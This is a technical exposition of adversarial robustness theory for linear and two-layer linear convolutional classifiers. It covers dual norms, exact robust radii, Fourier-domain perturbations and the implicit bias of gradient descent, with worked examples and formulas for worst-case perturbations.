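# Predicting which adversarial perturbations a classifier resists from the norm in which its margin is largest

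## The prediction and the concepts it uses

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly, changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and got wrong labels. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which generates such perturbations while the network is learning and trains it on them. This is slow because every training step includes a search for a damaging perturbation, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

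Ordinary training produces some resistance as a by-product, and theory predicts what kind for one simple family of networks. These networks have two layers, a convolution followed by a weighted sum, and no nonlinearity. If gradient descent trains such a network on data it can classify without error, the theory predicts that the network will tolerate perturbations as large as any linear classifier could tolerate on those data, provided one measures a perturbation by its strongest single frequency. People often also expect the same network to be fragile when one measures perturbations in the pixels themselves.

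Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) derived the first prediction in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* by combining two older results. One is a lemma from a 2009 textbook by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski on robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under worst-case data. It shows that finding the linear classifier that tolerates the largest perturbation is equivalent to finding the one with the smallest weights, provided the weights are measured in the right way. The other is a theorem about which weights gradient descent reaches, from *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* by Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), who studied how well networks generalise and did not discuss attacks.

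### Linear classifiers and separable data

To a classifier, an image of d pixels is a list x of d numbers. A linear classifier has a list w of d weights and an offset b, and it computes the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the score margin y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the classifier is right. When images have only two pixels, each image is a point on a plane, and the classifier's boundary is a straight line with one class on each side. With more pixels, the line becomes a hyperplane. Data are separable when some hyperplane puts every training point on its correct side, which is nearly always possible when there are more pixels than training images.

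The robust radius of a classifier is the largest perturbation size that leaves every training point correctly classified. A classifier is maximally robust if no other classifier of the same kind has a larger radius on the same data. Both definitions require choosing a measure of perturbation size.

### Norms and their unit balls

A norm assigns a size to a list of numbers. Three norms are most common in research on adversarial perturbations. For a perturbation δ, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel.

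The unit ball of a norm is the set of all perturbations whose size in that norm is 1 or less. For two pixels, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner inside the disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square lying flat around the disc. For three pixels, the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron, the ℓ2 ball is a round ball, and the ℓ∞ ball is a cube. Each corner of the octahedron is a perturbation that changes one pixel by 1, and each corner of the cube is a perturbation that changes all three pixels by 1.

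These differences grow with the number of pixels. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, and brightening each by 0.01 produces a change with ℓ∞ norm 0.01, ℓ2 norm 0.28 and ℓ1 norm 7.84. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 norm, but the ℓ∞ norm is 28 times larger and the ℓ1 norm 28 times smaller.

The best classifier also depends on the norm. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) has a two-dimensional example whose numbers can be reproduced by placing a point at (10, 1) and a point of the opposite class at (−10, −1). Against ℓ2 perturbations, the best weights are proportional to (10, 1) and tolerate any perturbation shorter than √101, about 10.05. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, the best weights are (1, 0), which tolerate changes of up to 10 per coordinate, while (10, 1) fails at about 9.18. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both coordinates by the full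 amount, so relying on the second coordinate helps the attacker more than the classifier.

### The dual norm

How far can a perturbation of size 1 push the score? For a perturbation norm N, the answer is the dual norm of the weights:

N*(w) = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with N(δ) ≤ 1.

Take w = (3, 4). If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit), δ = (1, 1) moves the score most, by 7, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. If the absolute changes may sum to at most 1 (an ℓ1 limit), the attacker puts all of the change into the second coordinate and moves the score by 4, the ℓ∞ norm of w. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, the best perturbation points along w and moves the score by 5, the ℓ2 norm of w. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. The robust radius is the smallest score margin divided by the dual norm of w.

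The ℓ∞ in "ℓ∞ margin" can refer to the norm of the perturbation, as in the two-point example, or to the norm of the weights. *Watch Your Step* (2026) uses the second convention when it reports that sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, favours a large ℓ∞ margin. By duality, the resulting classifier is maximally robust to ℓ1 perturbations, which is how Faghri and colleagues state the same result.

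### What a frequency means for an image and for a classifier

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of d numbers as a sum of d waves. In its unitary form, coefficient number k of a list w is

ŵ[k] = (1/√d) · Σ w[p] · exp(−2πi·pk/d), with p running from 0 to d − 1.

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles across the list, and its angle gives the wave's position. Past k = d/2, the same waves repeat in mirror image. Coefficient 0 corresponds to a wave with no cycles, which is a constant, so for an image it measures overall brightness. In a two-dimensional image, the waves are stripes of various widths and directions. The factor 1/√d makes the transform preserve ℓ2 length.

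Each coefficient of a weight vector describes how strongly the classifier's score responds to the corresponding wave in the input. We can compute w·x one frequency at a time, pairing each coefficient of w with the matching coefficient of x and summing the results. If ŵ[k] is zero, changing the amount of wave k in the image does not affect the score. A classifier is sparse in frequency when most of its coefficients are zero, so that its decision depends on only a few waves. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) describes this kind of behaviour in its theoretical model, where the trained network tells the classes apart using only the dominant frequencies of the main patterns in the data. The few waves a sparse classifier uses can be low-frequency, such as broad gradients, or high-frequency, such as fine texture.

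The Fourier-ℓ1 norm is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients, and the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm is the largest of those magnitudes. Two perturbations of a list of 784 pixels can both have ℓ2 length 1 but differ greatly in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. Changing one pixel by 1 spreads the change evenly over all the waves, so every coefficient has magnitude 1/28, about 0.036. Brightening every pixel by 1/28 puts the whole change into coefficient 0, which has magnitude 1, so the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm is 28 times as large. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Faghri, 2021), a doctoral thesis that reprints the original paper with some changes, adds this point about perturbations that are sparse in space and dense in frequency.

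Unlike the earlier shapes, the Fourier-ℓ∞ ball for three pixels is a cylinder of length 2 and radius √2. Its axis is the line on which all three pixel values are equal.

### A convolutional network that is still a linear classifier

A convolutional layer slides one set of weights, the filter, along the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. In the networks that Gunasekar and colleagues study, the filter is as long as the input and wraps around at the end, which makes the convolution circular. A final layer then takes a weighted sum of the results. A linear convolutional network omits the nonlinear function that practical networks put between layers.

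Without a nonlinearity between them, the layers combine into a single linear function. Suppose there are two pixels, the filter is (2, 1) and the final weights are (3, 1), ignoring a constant scaling factor. The convolution produces 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ + x₁. The final layer computes 3(2x₁ + x₂) + (2x₂ + x₁), which is 7x₁ + 5x₂. The network is therefore a linear classifier with w = (7, 5), and everything above about margins and dual norms applies to it. The network can also represent any linear classifier, because a filter with a single nonzero weight can pass the input through unchanged, and the final layer can have any weights.

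The architecture can still make a difference through its effect on training. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the exponential loss, each training point contributes exp(−score margin) to the total. If the weights separate the data, doubling them doubles every score margin and lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss toward zero for any separating hyperplane, so a low loss doesn't determine which one training will approach.

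Implicit bias, which is unrelated to the offset b, is the tendency of a training method to select one solution among the many that fit the data. Gradient descent applied directly to w moves toward the separator with the largest ℓ2 margin, and Gunasekar and colleagues showed that it does the same in fully connected linear networks of any depth. For two-layer linear convolutional networks, they proved that it instead moves toward the separator with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm among those whose score margins are all at least 1. The same classifiers are available in both cases, but gradient descent moves through them differently in the convolutional network because it adjusts the filter and the final layer, changing w only indirectly.

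Assuming full-width filters is a significant restriction, because image networks normally use filters a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) found in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that narrow filters shift the learned weights towards high frequencies.

### Resistance and fragility are separate claims

Faghri and colleagues proved that, under the conditions of the 2018 theorem, the two-layer network converges to a classifier that is maximally robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations of its training points. This means that no other linear classifier is robust within a larger radius on the same data. If the two classes lie close together, that radius may still be tiny.

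They did not prove that the network is fragile to spatial ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations. That expectation is partly justified, because a fully connected linear network reaches the largest ℓ2 radius available and the convolutional one can at best equal it. But a network can fall short of the best radius without being fragile. In the two-point example, the weights that are best against ℓ∞ perturbations have an ℓ2 radius only about half a per cent below the best. The margin ratio measures this shortfall by dividing the largest radius any linear classifier reaches in a given norm by the radius of the classifier in question. A ratio of 1 is optimal, and a claim of fragility needs a ratio well above 1. Computing the ratio requires the classifier's robustness profile, meaning its radii in several norms, since one radius is little guide to the others.

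Large margin ratios do occur in related problems. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) considers two images, one with a white dot on grey and one with a black dot. An unrestricted linear classifier tolerates ℓ2 perturbations up to length 1. A classifier that must give every shifted copy of an image the same label can use only coefficient 0, the overall brightness, and its radius drops to 1/√d. At 784 pixels, the margin ratio is 28. This example is suggestive, but the drop comes from requiring shift invariance, and a linear convolutional network with a free final layer does not have to be shift invariant. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) raises a more general concern, that adversarial training can generalise poorly when the implicit bias and the perturbation norm are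 "misaligned". Its setting also differs, because its networks were trained on perturbed inputs. The fragility claim has much weaker support than the other claim.

The full argument has four links:

1. For a linear classifier, the smallest score margin and the dual norm of the weights together give the exact robust radius.
2. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the weights is dual to the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation.
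3. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network converges in direction to the separator with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm.
4. A classifier with the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ radius has small radii against spatial ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

Predicting resistance requires only the first three links, but predicting fragility also requires the fourth, which no theorem in either founding paper establishes. The third link also assumes that training never stops, the data are separable and the network is linear. The resulting guarantee covers only perturbations of the training points. Image classifiers used in practice are trained for a finite time, receive images they have never seen and contain many nonlinear layers, so for them the theory offers a hypothesis to test.

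## Why the dual norm of the weights gives the exact robust radius

For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers the score margin by exactly ε times the dual norm of w. This holds for every perturbation norm and follows almost directly from the definition of the dual norm. For a deep network, by contrast, finding the worst perturbation takes a numerical search, which can miss it.

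### The worst perturbation

Adding a perturbation δ to an input x with label y changes the score margin to

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

The attacker controls only the last term. By definition, w·u is at most N\*(w) for any perturbation u of size 1. Since u and −u have the same size, w·u cannot fall below −N\*(w) either. Every perturbation δ is N(δ) times a perturbation of size 1, so

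|w·δ| ≤ N(δ) · N\*(w).

For ℓ2 this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ it is a case of Hölder's inequality. A perturbation of size at most ε therefore leaves a score margin of at least y(w·x + b) − ε·N\*(w).

So far this is only a lower bound. It is exact because the unit ball of a norm is bounded and includes its own surface, so some perturbation u in the ball makes w·u equal to N\*(w). The attacker's best choice is then δ = −yεu. The perturbations found for w = (3, 4) in the previous section generalise as follows:

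- With an ℓ∞ limit, |w·δ| ≤ ε·Σ|w_p|, and δ_p = −yε·sign(w_p) reaches this bound.
- With an ℓ2 limit, |w·δ| ≤ ε·‖w‖₂, and δ = −yε·w/‖w‖₂ reaches it.
- With an ℓ1 limit, |w·δ| is at most ε times the largest |w_p|, and a change of ε in that coordinate alone reaches it.

Faghri and colleagues credit the ℓ∞ case to Ian Goodfellow and co-authors, who observed in 2014 that the most damaging change to a linear model's input follows the signs of the model's gradient.

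### The distance to the boundary

The attacker succeeds once ε·N\*(w) reaches the score margin. The smallest perturbation that brings x to the decision boundary therefore has size

y(w·x + b) / N\*(w).

Every smaller perturbation leaves the label unchanged, and at exactly this size the worst perturbation produces a score of zero, which is a tie.

In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) derived a closed form for the point on a plane nearest to a given point in an arbitrary norm. He wanted to find the plane that minimises the total distance from misclassified points to it, a problem for which earlier methods had substituted easier ones. According to Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, such distance formulas already existed in other settings, but Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use them for linear classification.

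For w = (3, 4), b = −2 and the input x = (2, 2) with label +1, the score margin is 6 + 8 − 2 = 12. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of w are 4, 5 and 7, so the distances to the boundary are 12/4 = 3 in ℓ1, 12/5 = 2.4 in ℓ2 and 12/7, about 1.71, in ℓ∞. The nearest boundary point is different in each norm. The table gives the perturbation that reaches each point, measured in all three norms.

| Perturbation | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
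|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (−1.44, −1.92) | 3.36 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| (−12/7, −12/7) | 3.43 | 2.42 | 1.71 |

All three perturbations bring the score to zero, and the smallest entry in each column belongs to the perturbation built for that norm. The ℓ1 value of 3 and the ℓ∞ value of 1.71 measure size differently, so the larger number does not show that the classifier is more robust to ℓ1 perturbations. A fair comparison uses the margin ratio.

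### Any linear classifier and any input

The derivation does not depend on training, so the weights could be random, half-trained or set by hand, and x could be a training image, a new image or noise. If the classifier gets x wrong, the score margin is negative, and the formula returns minus the distance to the boundary, as Yu (2024) explains in the lecture notes *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*.

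The formula also covers linear convolutional networks. The two-pixel network from the previous section has w = (7, 5), whose ℓ1 norm is 12, so an input with a score margin of 6 tolerates changes of up to 0.5 per pixel. Faghri and colleagues also estimated radii by attacking linear models with perturbations of many sizes and recording the largest size that caused no errors. They used this slower method because researchers have to evaluate nonlinear networks this way. They also plotted the directly computed margins.

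The formula allows the attacker to make a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. If the attacker has to produce a valid image, the formula still gives a guaranteed radius, but the true radius may be larger.

### Three problems with the same solution

So far the classifier was fixed. Training chooses one, and theorems about training usually describe the choice as a largest margin or a smallest norm, without mentioning an attacker. The lemma from the textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski connects these descriptions to robustness, and Faghri and colleagues prove it for general norms. On separable data, three problems are equivalent:

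1. Maximise the robust radius. Find the w and b that allow the largest ε such that yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) > 0 for every training point i and every δ with N(δ) ≤ ε.
2. Maximise the margin. Among all w and b with N\*(w) ≤ 1, find those whose smallest score margin is largest.
3. Minimise the norm. Among all w and b that give every training point a score margin of at least 1, find those with the smallest N\*(w).

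To prove it, let m be a classifier's smallest score margin on the training data. The worst perturbation lowers every score margin by ε·N\*(w), so the long condition in the radius problem reduces to m > ε·N\*(w), which does not involve the perturbation δ. The robust radius is therefore m/N\*(w), and the radius problem is to maximise this ratio.

Dividing by N\*(w) requires w ≠ 0. This holds for any classifier that separates data containing both classes, because w = 0 would give every input the same score b and therefore the same label.

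Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the hyperplane. It also leaves the ratio unchanged, because m and N\*(w) scale by the same factor. One can therefore choose any convenient scale.

Suppose we scale every separator so that N\*(w) = 1. The ratio is then m, so maximising the radius means maximising the smallest score margin. The margin problem also allows weights with a dual norm below 1, but these are never optimal. A separator has a positive m, so if its dual norm is 0.5, doubling w and b doubles m and raises the dual norm only to 1, which is still allowed.

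If we instead scale every separator so that m = 1, the ratio becomes 1/N\*(w), and maximising the radius means minimising the dual norm. The norm problem requires score margins of at least 1, but at its solution the smallest is exactly 1. If all of them exceeded 1, scaling w and b down slightly would reduce the norm without breaking any constraint. The largest robust radius is therefore 1 divided by the smallest dual norm, and dividing the norm problem's solution by its dual norm gives a solution of the margin problem.

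In the two-point example from the previous section, (10, 1) is in one class and (−10, −1) is in the other. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the relevant weight norm is ℓ1. The norm problem has the solution w = (0.1, 0) with b = 0, which gives both points a score margin of 1. The ℓ1 norm of w is 0.1, so the best radius is 1/0.1 = 10. Dividing w by 0.1 gives (1, 0), which solves the margin problem with a smallest score margin of 10.

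The proof requires the data to be separable. If they are not, no weights satisfy the constraints of the norm problem, and w = 0, which is useless as a classifier, is an optimal solution to the margin problem.

The norm problem is the easiest to compute because it contains neither ε nor δ and is convex, so standard software can find the global optimum. Faghri and colleagues solved it this way to obtain the best possible radius and compared the trained models against it. This radius depends only on the data and the perturbation norm, not on a loss function.

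Yu proves that the largest margin is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes, measured in the perturbation norm. The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points. No linear classifier can do better. If it tolerates a perturbation at every training point of a class, it also tolerates it at every weighted average of those points. The closest points of the two hulls meet if each moves halfway towards the other, and no classifier can give the meeting point both labels. In the two-point example, the points are 20 apart in ℓ∞, 2√101 in ℓ2 and 22 in ℓ1, so the best radii are 10, √101 and 11.

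More than one classifier can be maximally robust. Suppose one point is at (1, 1) and a point of the opposite class is at (−1, −1). Against ℓ∞ perturbations, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all achieve the largest possible radius, which is 1. Their ℓ2 radii are 1, 1 and √2. Proving only that training finds some maximally ℓ∞-robust classifier would therefore not determine its ℓ2 radius.

### The offset

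The offset b sets the position of the hyperplane. It does not affect how much a perturbation changes the score, and it does not appear in the norm that the third problem minimises. For fixed weights, let p be the smallest value of w·x in the positive class and q the largest in the negative class. The best offset, b = −(p + q)/2, puts the boundary halfway between them, and the robust radius is then (p − q)/(2N\*(w)).

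This matters because the training theorems that Faghri and colleagues use are for classifiers without an offset. The theorem on convolutional networks also concerns scores of the form w·x, so it implies maximal robustness only among hyperplanes through the origin. A classifier with a free offset may have a larger radius.

As a remedy, Faghri and colleagues suggest either giving every input an extra coordinate fixed at 1, whose weight acts as b, or subtracting the mean from the data before training. Neither is exact in general. Suppose the inputs have one coordinate, with one point at 1 and a point of the opposite class at −4. A free offset puts the boundary at −1.5 and gives a radius of 2.5, whereas without an offset the boundary stays at 0 and the radius is 1.

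With the extra coordinate, gradient descent on w and b approaches the separator that minimises w² + b², because the offset is now one of the weights. That separator has w = b = ½, so its boundary is at −1 and its radius is 2. In effect, its margin also accounts for changes to the constant coordinate, which no attacker can make. Subtracting the mean gives the full radius of 2.5 in this example, but only because the classes are the same size. A second training point at 1 would move the mean to −2/3 and reduce the radius to about 1.67.

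### More than two classes

Image classifiers usually choose among several classes. A linear classifier of this kind has weights w_k and an offset b_k for each class k, and it picks the class with the highest score. For an input of class y, the lead over a rival class j is

(w_y − w_j)·x + b_y − b_j.

The lead over class j is the score of a two-class linear classifier with weights w_y − w_j. The smallest perturbation that produces a tie with class j therefore has size equal to this lead divided by N\*(w_y − w_j), and the input's robust radius is the smallest of these sizes over all rivals. This expression is exact for linear scores, and Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, use it with gradients in place of the weights to approximate distances in deep networks. They note that Huang and co-authors had derived it independently in 2015.

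The class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest target. Suppose class A has weights (3, 4), class B has (0, 0) and class C has (2, 4), with no offsets. At x = (5, −0.75), the scores are 12 for A, 0 for B and 7 for C. C trails A by only 5, but w_A − w_C is (1, 0), so an ℓ∞ attacker needs a change of 5 to produce a tie with C. A change of 12/7 is enough to produce a tie with B, because w_A − w_B is (3, 4).

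The norms of the individual weight vectors can greatly underestimate the robust radius. Since N\*(w_A − w_C) is at most N\*(w_A) + N\*(w_C), they give a guaranteed radius against C. Here that radius is 5/(7 + 6), about 0.38, but the true distance is 5 because the two vectors are nearly the same and their shared part cancels in w_A − w_C.

The three problems are also no longer equivalent in general, because each pair of classes has its own dual norm N\*(w_y − w_j) and a single rescaling cannot set all of them to 1. Maximising the smallest lead while keeping every pair's dual norm at or below 1 gives a lower bound on the best radius, which may not be tight.

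### Two meanings of "ℓ∞ margin"

Many authors call the score margin "the margin", but Yu warns that this is safe only while the norm of w stays constant. Tsilivis and colleagues mention the name "confidence margin". Elsayed and colleagues distinguish the margin in the output space from the margin in the input space.

The other ambiguity is whether a margin's name refers to the norm of the weights or the norm of the perturbation, and usage roughly follows the field of research. Papers on optimisers tend to name the norm of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) defines the maximum ℓ∞-margin as the largest value that the smallest score margin can take when ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1. It proves that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, approaches this maximum. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) calls the same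 quantity the max-norm margin. As with sign gradient descent, convergence to this maximum predicts robustness to ℓ1 perturbations.

Researchers who study attacks tend to name a margin after the norm that measures the perturbation. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the "ℓ∞-norm margin" of an image is the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation that the DeepFool attack finds. Elsayed and colleagues also use "ℓ∞ margin" to mean a distance between inputs. For a linear classifier, the ℓ∞ margin is the score margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of w.

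Confusing the two senses of "ℓ∞ margin" leads to wrong predictions. In the two-point example, the weights (1, 1) maximise the ℓ∞ margin in the optimiser sense, with a score margin of 11. They tolerate ℓ1 perturbations up to 11, the best possible, but ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 11/2 = 5.5, while the weights (1, 0) tolerate ℓ∞ perturbations up to 10. A reader who took "ℓ∞ margin" to mean ℓ∞ distance would wrongly expect (1, 1) to be optimal against ℓ∞ perturbations too.

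Reading the name correctly is not enough to predict what Adam will do in practice. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* cites earlier results that Adam converges to the ℓ2 solution if the small stability constant in its update rule stays fixed and positive, and reaches the max-norm margin only without that constant. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam also converges to the ℓ2 solution when it processes one example at a time.

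Naming also varies in the literature on support vector machines, which are classifiers trained to have the largest margin. In *On ℓp-Support Vector Machines and Multidimensional Kernels*, Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020) name their machines after the norm of w, but Audet and colleagues name plane separation after the norm that measures distance. An "ℓ1 support vector machine" and "L∞-norm separation" therefore both divide by the ℓ1 norm of w. Blanco and colleagues also define the margin as 2/‖w‖ₚ, the full width of the empty band between the classes, which is twice the robust radius.

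Faghri and colleagues state their lemma with the dual norm of w but define the margin with the ordinary norm in the next sentence. Their proof supports the dual norm. The slip makes no difference in ℓ2, which is its own dual, but in the earlier example with w = (3, 4), it would give an ℓ∞ distance of 3 instead of 12/7.

The safest way to read any of these results is to ignore the name and take the dual of the norm applied to w.

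## The Fourier pair of norms and its worst perturbation

The Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the weights is dual to the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. The proof is short because the unitary Fourier transform, like a rotation, changes the coordinates of w and δ but preserves their inner product w·δ.

### Proof of the duality

Write conj(z) for the complex conjugate of z, which has the same magnitude as z and the opposite angle. For real lists w and δ,

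w·δ = Σ ŵ[k]·conj(δ̂[k]), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

Substituting the definition of the transform into the right-hand side verifies this. Each product w[p]δ[q] then appears with the factor (1/d)·Σ exp(−2πi·k(p − q)/d). If p = q, every term in the sum is 1, so the factor is 1. If p ≠ q, the terms are evenly spaced around the unit circle and cancel, so the factor is 0. The remaining products w[p]δ[p] add up to w·δ.

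The magnitude of a sum is at most the sum of the magnitudes, so

|w·δ| ≤ Σ |ŵ[k]|·|δ̂[k]| ≤ (largest |δ̂[k]|) · Σ |ŵ[k]|.

A perturbation with Fourier-ℓ∞ norm 1 can therefore move the score by at most the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w. The perturbation with δ̂[k] = ŵ[k]/|ŵ[k]| reaches this bound. Each of its coefficients has magnitude 1 and the same phase (angle) as ŵ[k], so each product in the sum equals |ŵ[k]| and no terms cancel.

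We still have to show that the best perturbation is real. An image has d real pixel values, but d arbitrary complex coefficients contain 2d real numbers, so most choices of coefficients do not correspond to any image. Faghri and colleagues let δ be complex when they prove the duality, and treat real perturbations separately when they derive their attack. A list is real exactly when its coefficients have conjugate symmetry, meaning that coefficient d − k is the conjugate of coefficient k. Coefficient 0, and coefficient d/2 if d is even, are their own partners and must be real. The weights w are real, so ŵ has this symmetry. Partners have equal magnitudes, so dividing each coefficient by its magnitude preserves the symmetry, and the best complex perturbation is therefore real. Where ŵ[k] is zero, the phase makes no difference, and we can set δ̂[k] to zero.

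The proof works for any unitary transform, including the two-dimensional Fourier transform applied to each colour channel of an image and the unitary form of the discrete cosine transform, whose real coefficients have signs instead of phases. *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2020) limits the largest coefficient in a cosine-transform basis. An earlier attack in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) does the same with the transform used in JPEG compression, but that transform loses information, so the duality does not apply to it unchanged.

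### The worst perturbation

An attacker with a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of ε should choose

δ̂[k] = −yε · ŵ[k]/|ŵ[k]|.

This lowers the score margin by ε·Σ|ŵ[k]|, so the robust radius is the smallest score margin divided by Σ|ŵ[k]|. The formula closely resembles the one for spatial ℓ∞ perturbations, because z/|z| is the complex counterpart of a sign.

In the pixels, each pair of partners k and d − k contributes the wave

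−y · (2ε/√d) · cos(2πkp/d + θ_k),

where θ_k is the phase of ŵ[k]. The perturbation thus contains every wave that the classifier responds to, positioned to do the most damage. All of these waves are equally strong, even where the classifier's response is slight, because using one frequency fully does not reduce what the attacker may do at another.

Take w = (3, 2, 1, 0) and an input with label −1, so that the attacker wants to raise the score.

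| k | ŵ[k] | Magnitude of ŵ[k] | Worst δ̂[k] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | ε |
| 1 | 1 − i | 1.41 | ε(1 − i)/√2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | ε |
| 3 | 1 + i | 1.41 | ε(1 + i)/√2 |

The magnitudes add up to 6.83. Transforming the last column back gives δ = ε·(1.71, 0.71, 0.29, −0.71), which is real, and w·δ = 6.83ε, matching the sum. The last pixel has zero weight, so changing it has no direct effect on the score, but it lets the other pixels change by more while the coefficients stay within their limits.

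### The iterative version for nonlinear models

A nonlinear model has no single w, so Faghri and colleagues use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current input and transform it to ĝ.
2. Replace each coefficient ĝ[k] by ε·ĝ[k]/|ĝ[k]|.
3. Transform the result back to pixels and add it to the input.

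For a linear classifier, g is a negative multiple of yw, so one round produces the exact worst perturbation. Further rounds help only when the gradient changes with the input.

Each round of the printed algorithm takes a step of full size ε without limiting the total perturbation, so after m rounds the total's Fourier-ℓ∞ norm can reach mε, as it does on a linear classifier. Faghri's thesis reprints the algorithm unchanged. An implementation that respects the limit needs a projection, which the appendix to the original paper supplies. If a coefficient of the total perturbation has a magnitude above ε, the projection reduces the magnitude to ε and keeps the phase. This takes little computation because each coefficient can be handled separately. It is also sensible to take steps smaller than ε, to skip coefficients of ĝ that are zero, and to discard the tiny imaginary parts that rounding errors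 leave in the pixels.

### A separate limit for each frequency

Suppose the attacker has a different limit ε_k at each frequency, so that |δ̂[k]| ≤ ε_k. The same argument shows that the score margin falls by at most

Σ ε_k·|ŵ[k]|,

and that δ̂[k] = −yε_k·ŵ[k]/|ŵ[k]| achieves this. Faghri and colleagues suggest using such a set of limits to make perturbations resemble natural corruptions such as blur. Partners need equal limits. If ε_k and ε_{d−k} differ, conjugate symmetry forces both coefficients to obey the smaller one, and the sum overstates the damage unless one replaces both limits by that smaller value.

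This is an instance of a more general theorem by Bertsimas and co-authors, which the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) includes. The theorem concerns uncertainty sets of the form ‖Mδ‖ ≤ Δ, where M is any invertible matrix, and gives the worst case as Δ times the dual norm of (Mᵀ)⁻¹w. Here M would take the Fourier transform and divide coefficient k by its limit ε_k. The theorem does not cover a limit of zero, because M would have to divide by it, but the direct argument covers that case.

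Zero limits are what one needs to confine an attack to a band of frequencies. For a low-frequency attack, set ε_k = ε for k near 0 and, because of the mirror image, near d, and set the other limits to zero. A high-frequency attack uses the values of k around d/2. In either case the score margin falls by ε times the sum of |ŵ[k]| over the band. With w = (3, 2, 1, 0) and a score margin of 6, the radii are:

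| Frequencies the attacker may use | Sum of magnitudes | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.83 | 0.88 |
| Only k = 0 (overall brightness) | 3 | 2 |
| Only k = 1 and its partner k = 3 | 2.83 | 2.12 |
| Only k = 2 (the fastest wave) | 1 | 6 |

For a given input, the reciprocals of the three band radii add up to the reciprocal of the full radius. The radius in any band is therefore at least as large as the full radius, so a guarantee against all frequencies also protects against each band. However, the separator that is most robust across all frequencies need not be the most robust in each band. Training that minimises the unweighted sum may put much of that sum into low frequencies, and a separator with a larger sum could then resist low-frequency attacks better. Faghri and colleagues note that their result does not distinguish between low and high frequencies.

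Many attacks called "frequency-based" impose a different limit. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concentrates the perturbation in chosen cosine waves but measures its size with an ordinary pixel norm. If the perturbation were strictly restricted to those waves and had an ℓ2 limit of ε, the worst perturbation would lower a linear classifier's score margin by ε times the ℓ2 norm of the part of w in those waves, rather than by a sum of magnitudes. With a pixel ℓ∞ limit, the drop generally has no closed form, because the sign perturbation usually contains other frequencies.

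Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, criticise this mismatch between the transform and the limit. They use Gabor frames, which are sets of localised waves that outnumber the image's pixels, and require δ·Mδ ≤ ε² for a matrix M built from the frame. The steepest step again has a closed form, proportional to M⁻¹g, and for a linear classifier the largest fall is ε√(w·M⁻¹w). This is a weighted ℓ2 limit, so the attacker has to divide one budget among the waves, unlike when each frequency has its own limit.

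### Units and comparisons between radii

The size of a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius depends on how the transform is scaled. Most software libraries omit the unitary transform's factor of 1/√d by default, which makes every coefficient √d times larger, so a limit of ε on the unitary coefficients becomes ε√d on the library's. For one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image, √d is 32, so a limit of 8/255 becomes about 1.004. A program that applied 8/255 directly to the unscaled coefficients would run an attack 32 times too weak. With unscaled coefficients, the right-hand side of the inner-product identity also needs a factor of 1/d, as does the sum of magnitudes in the formula for the worst fall.

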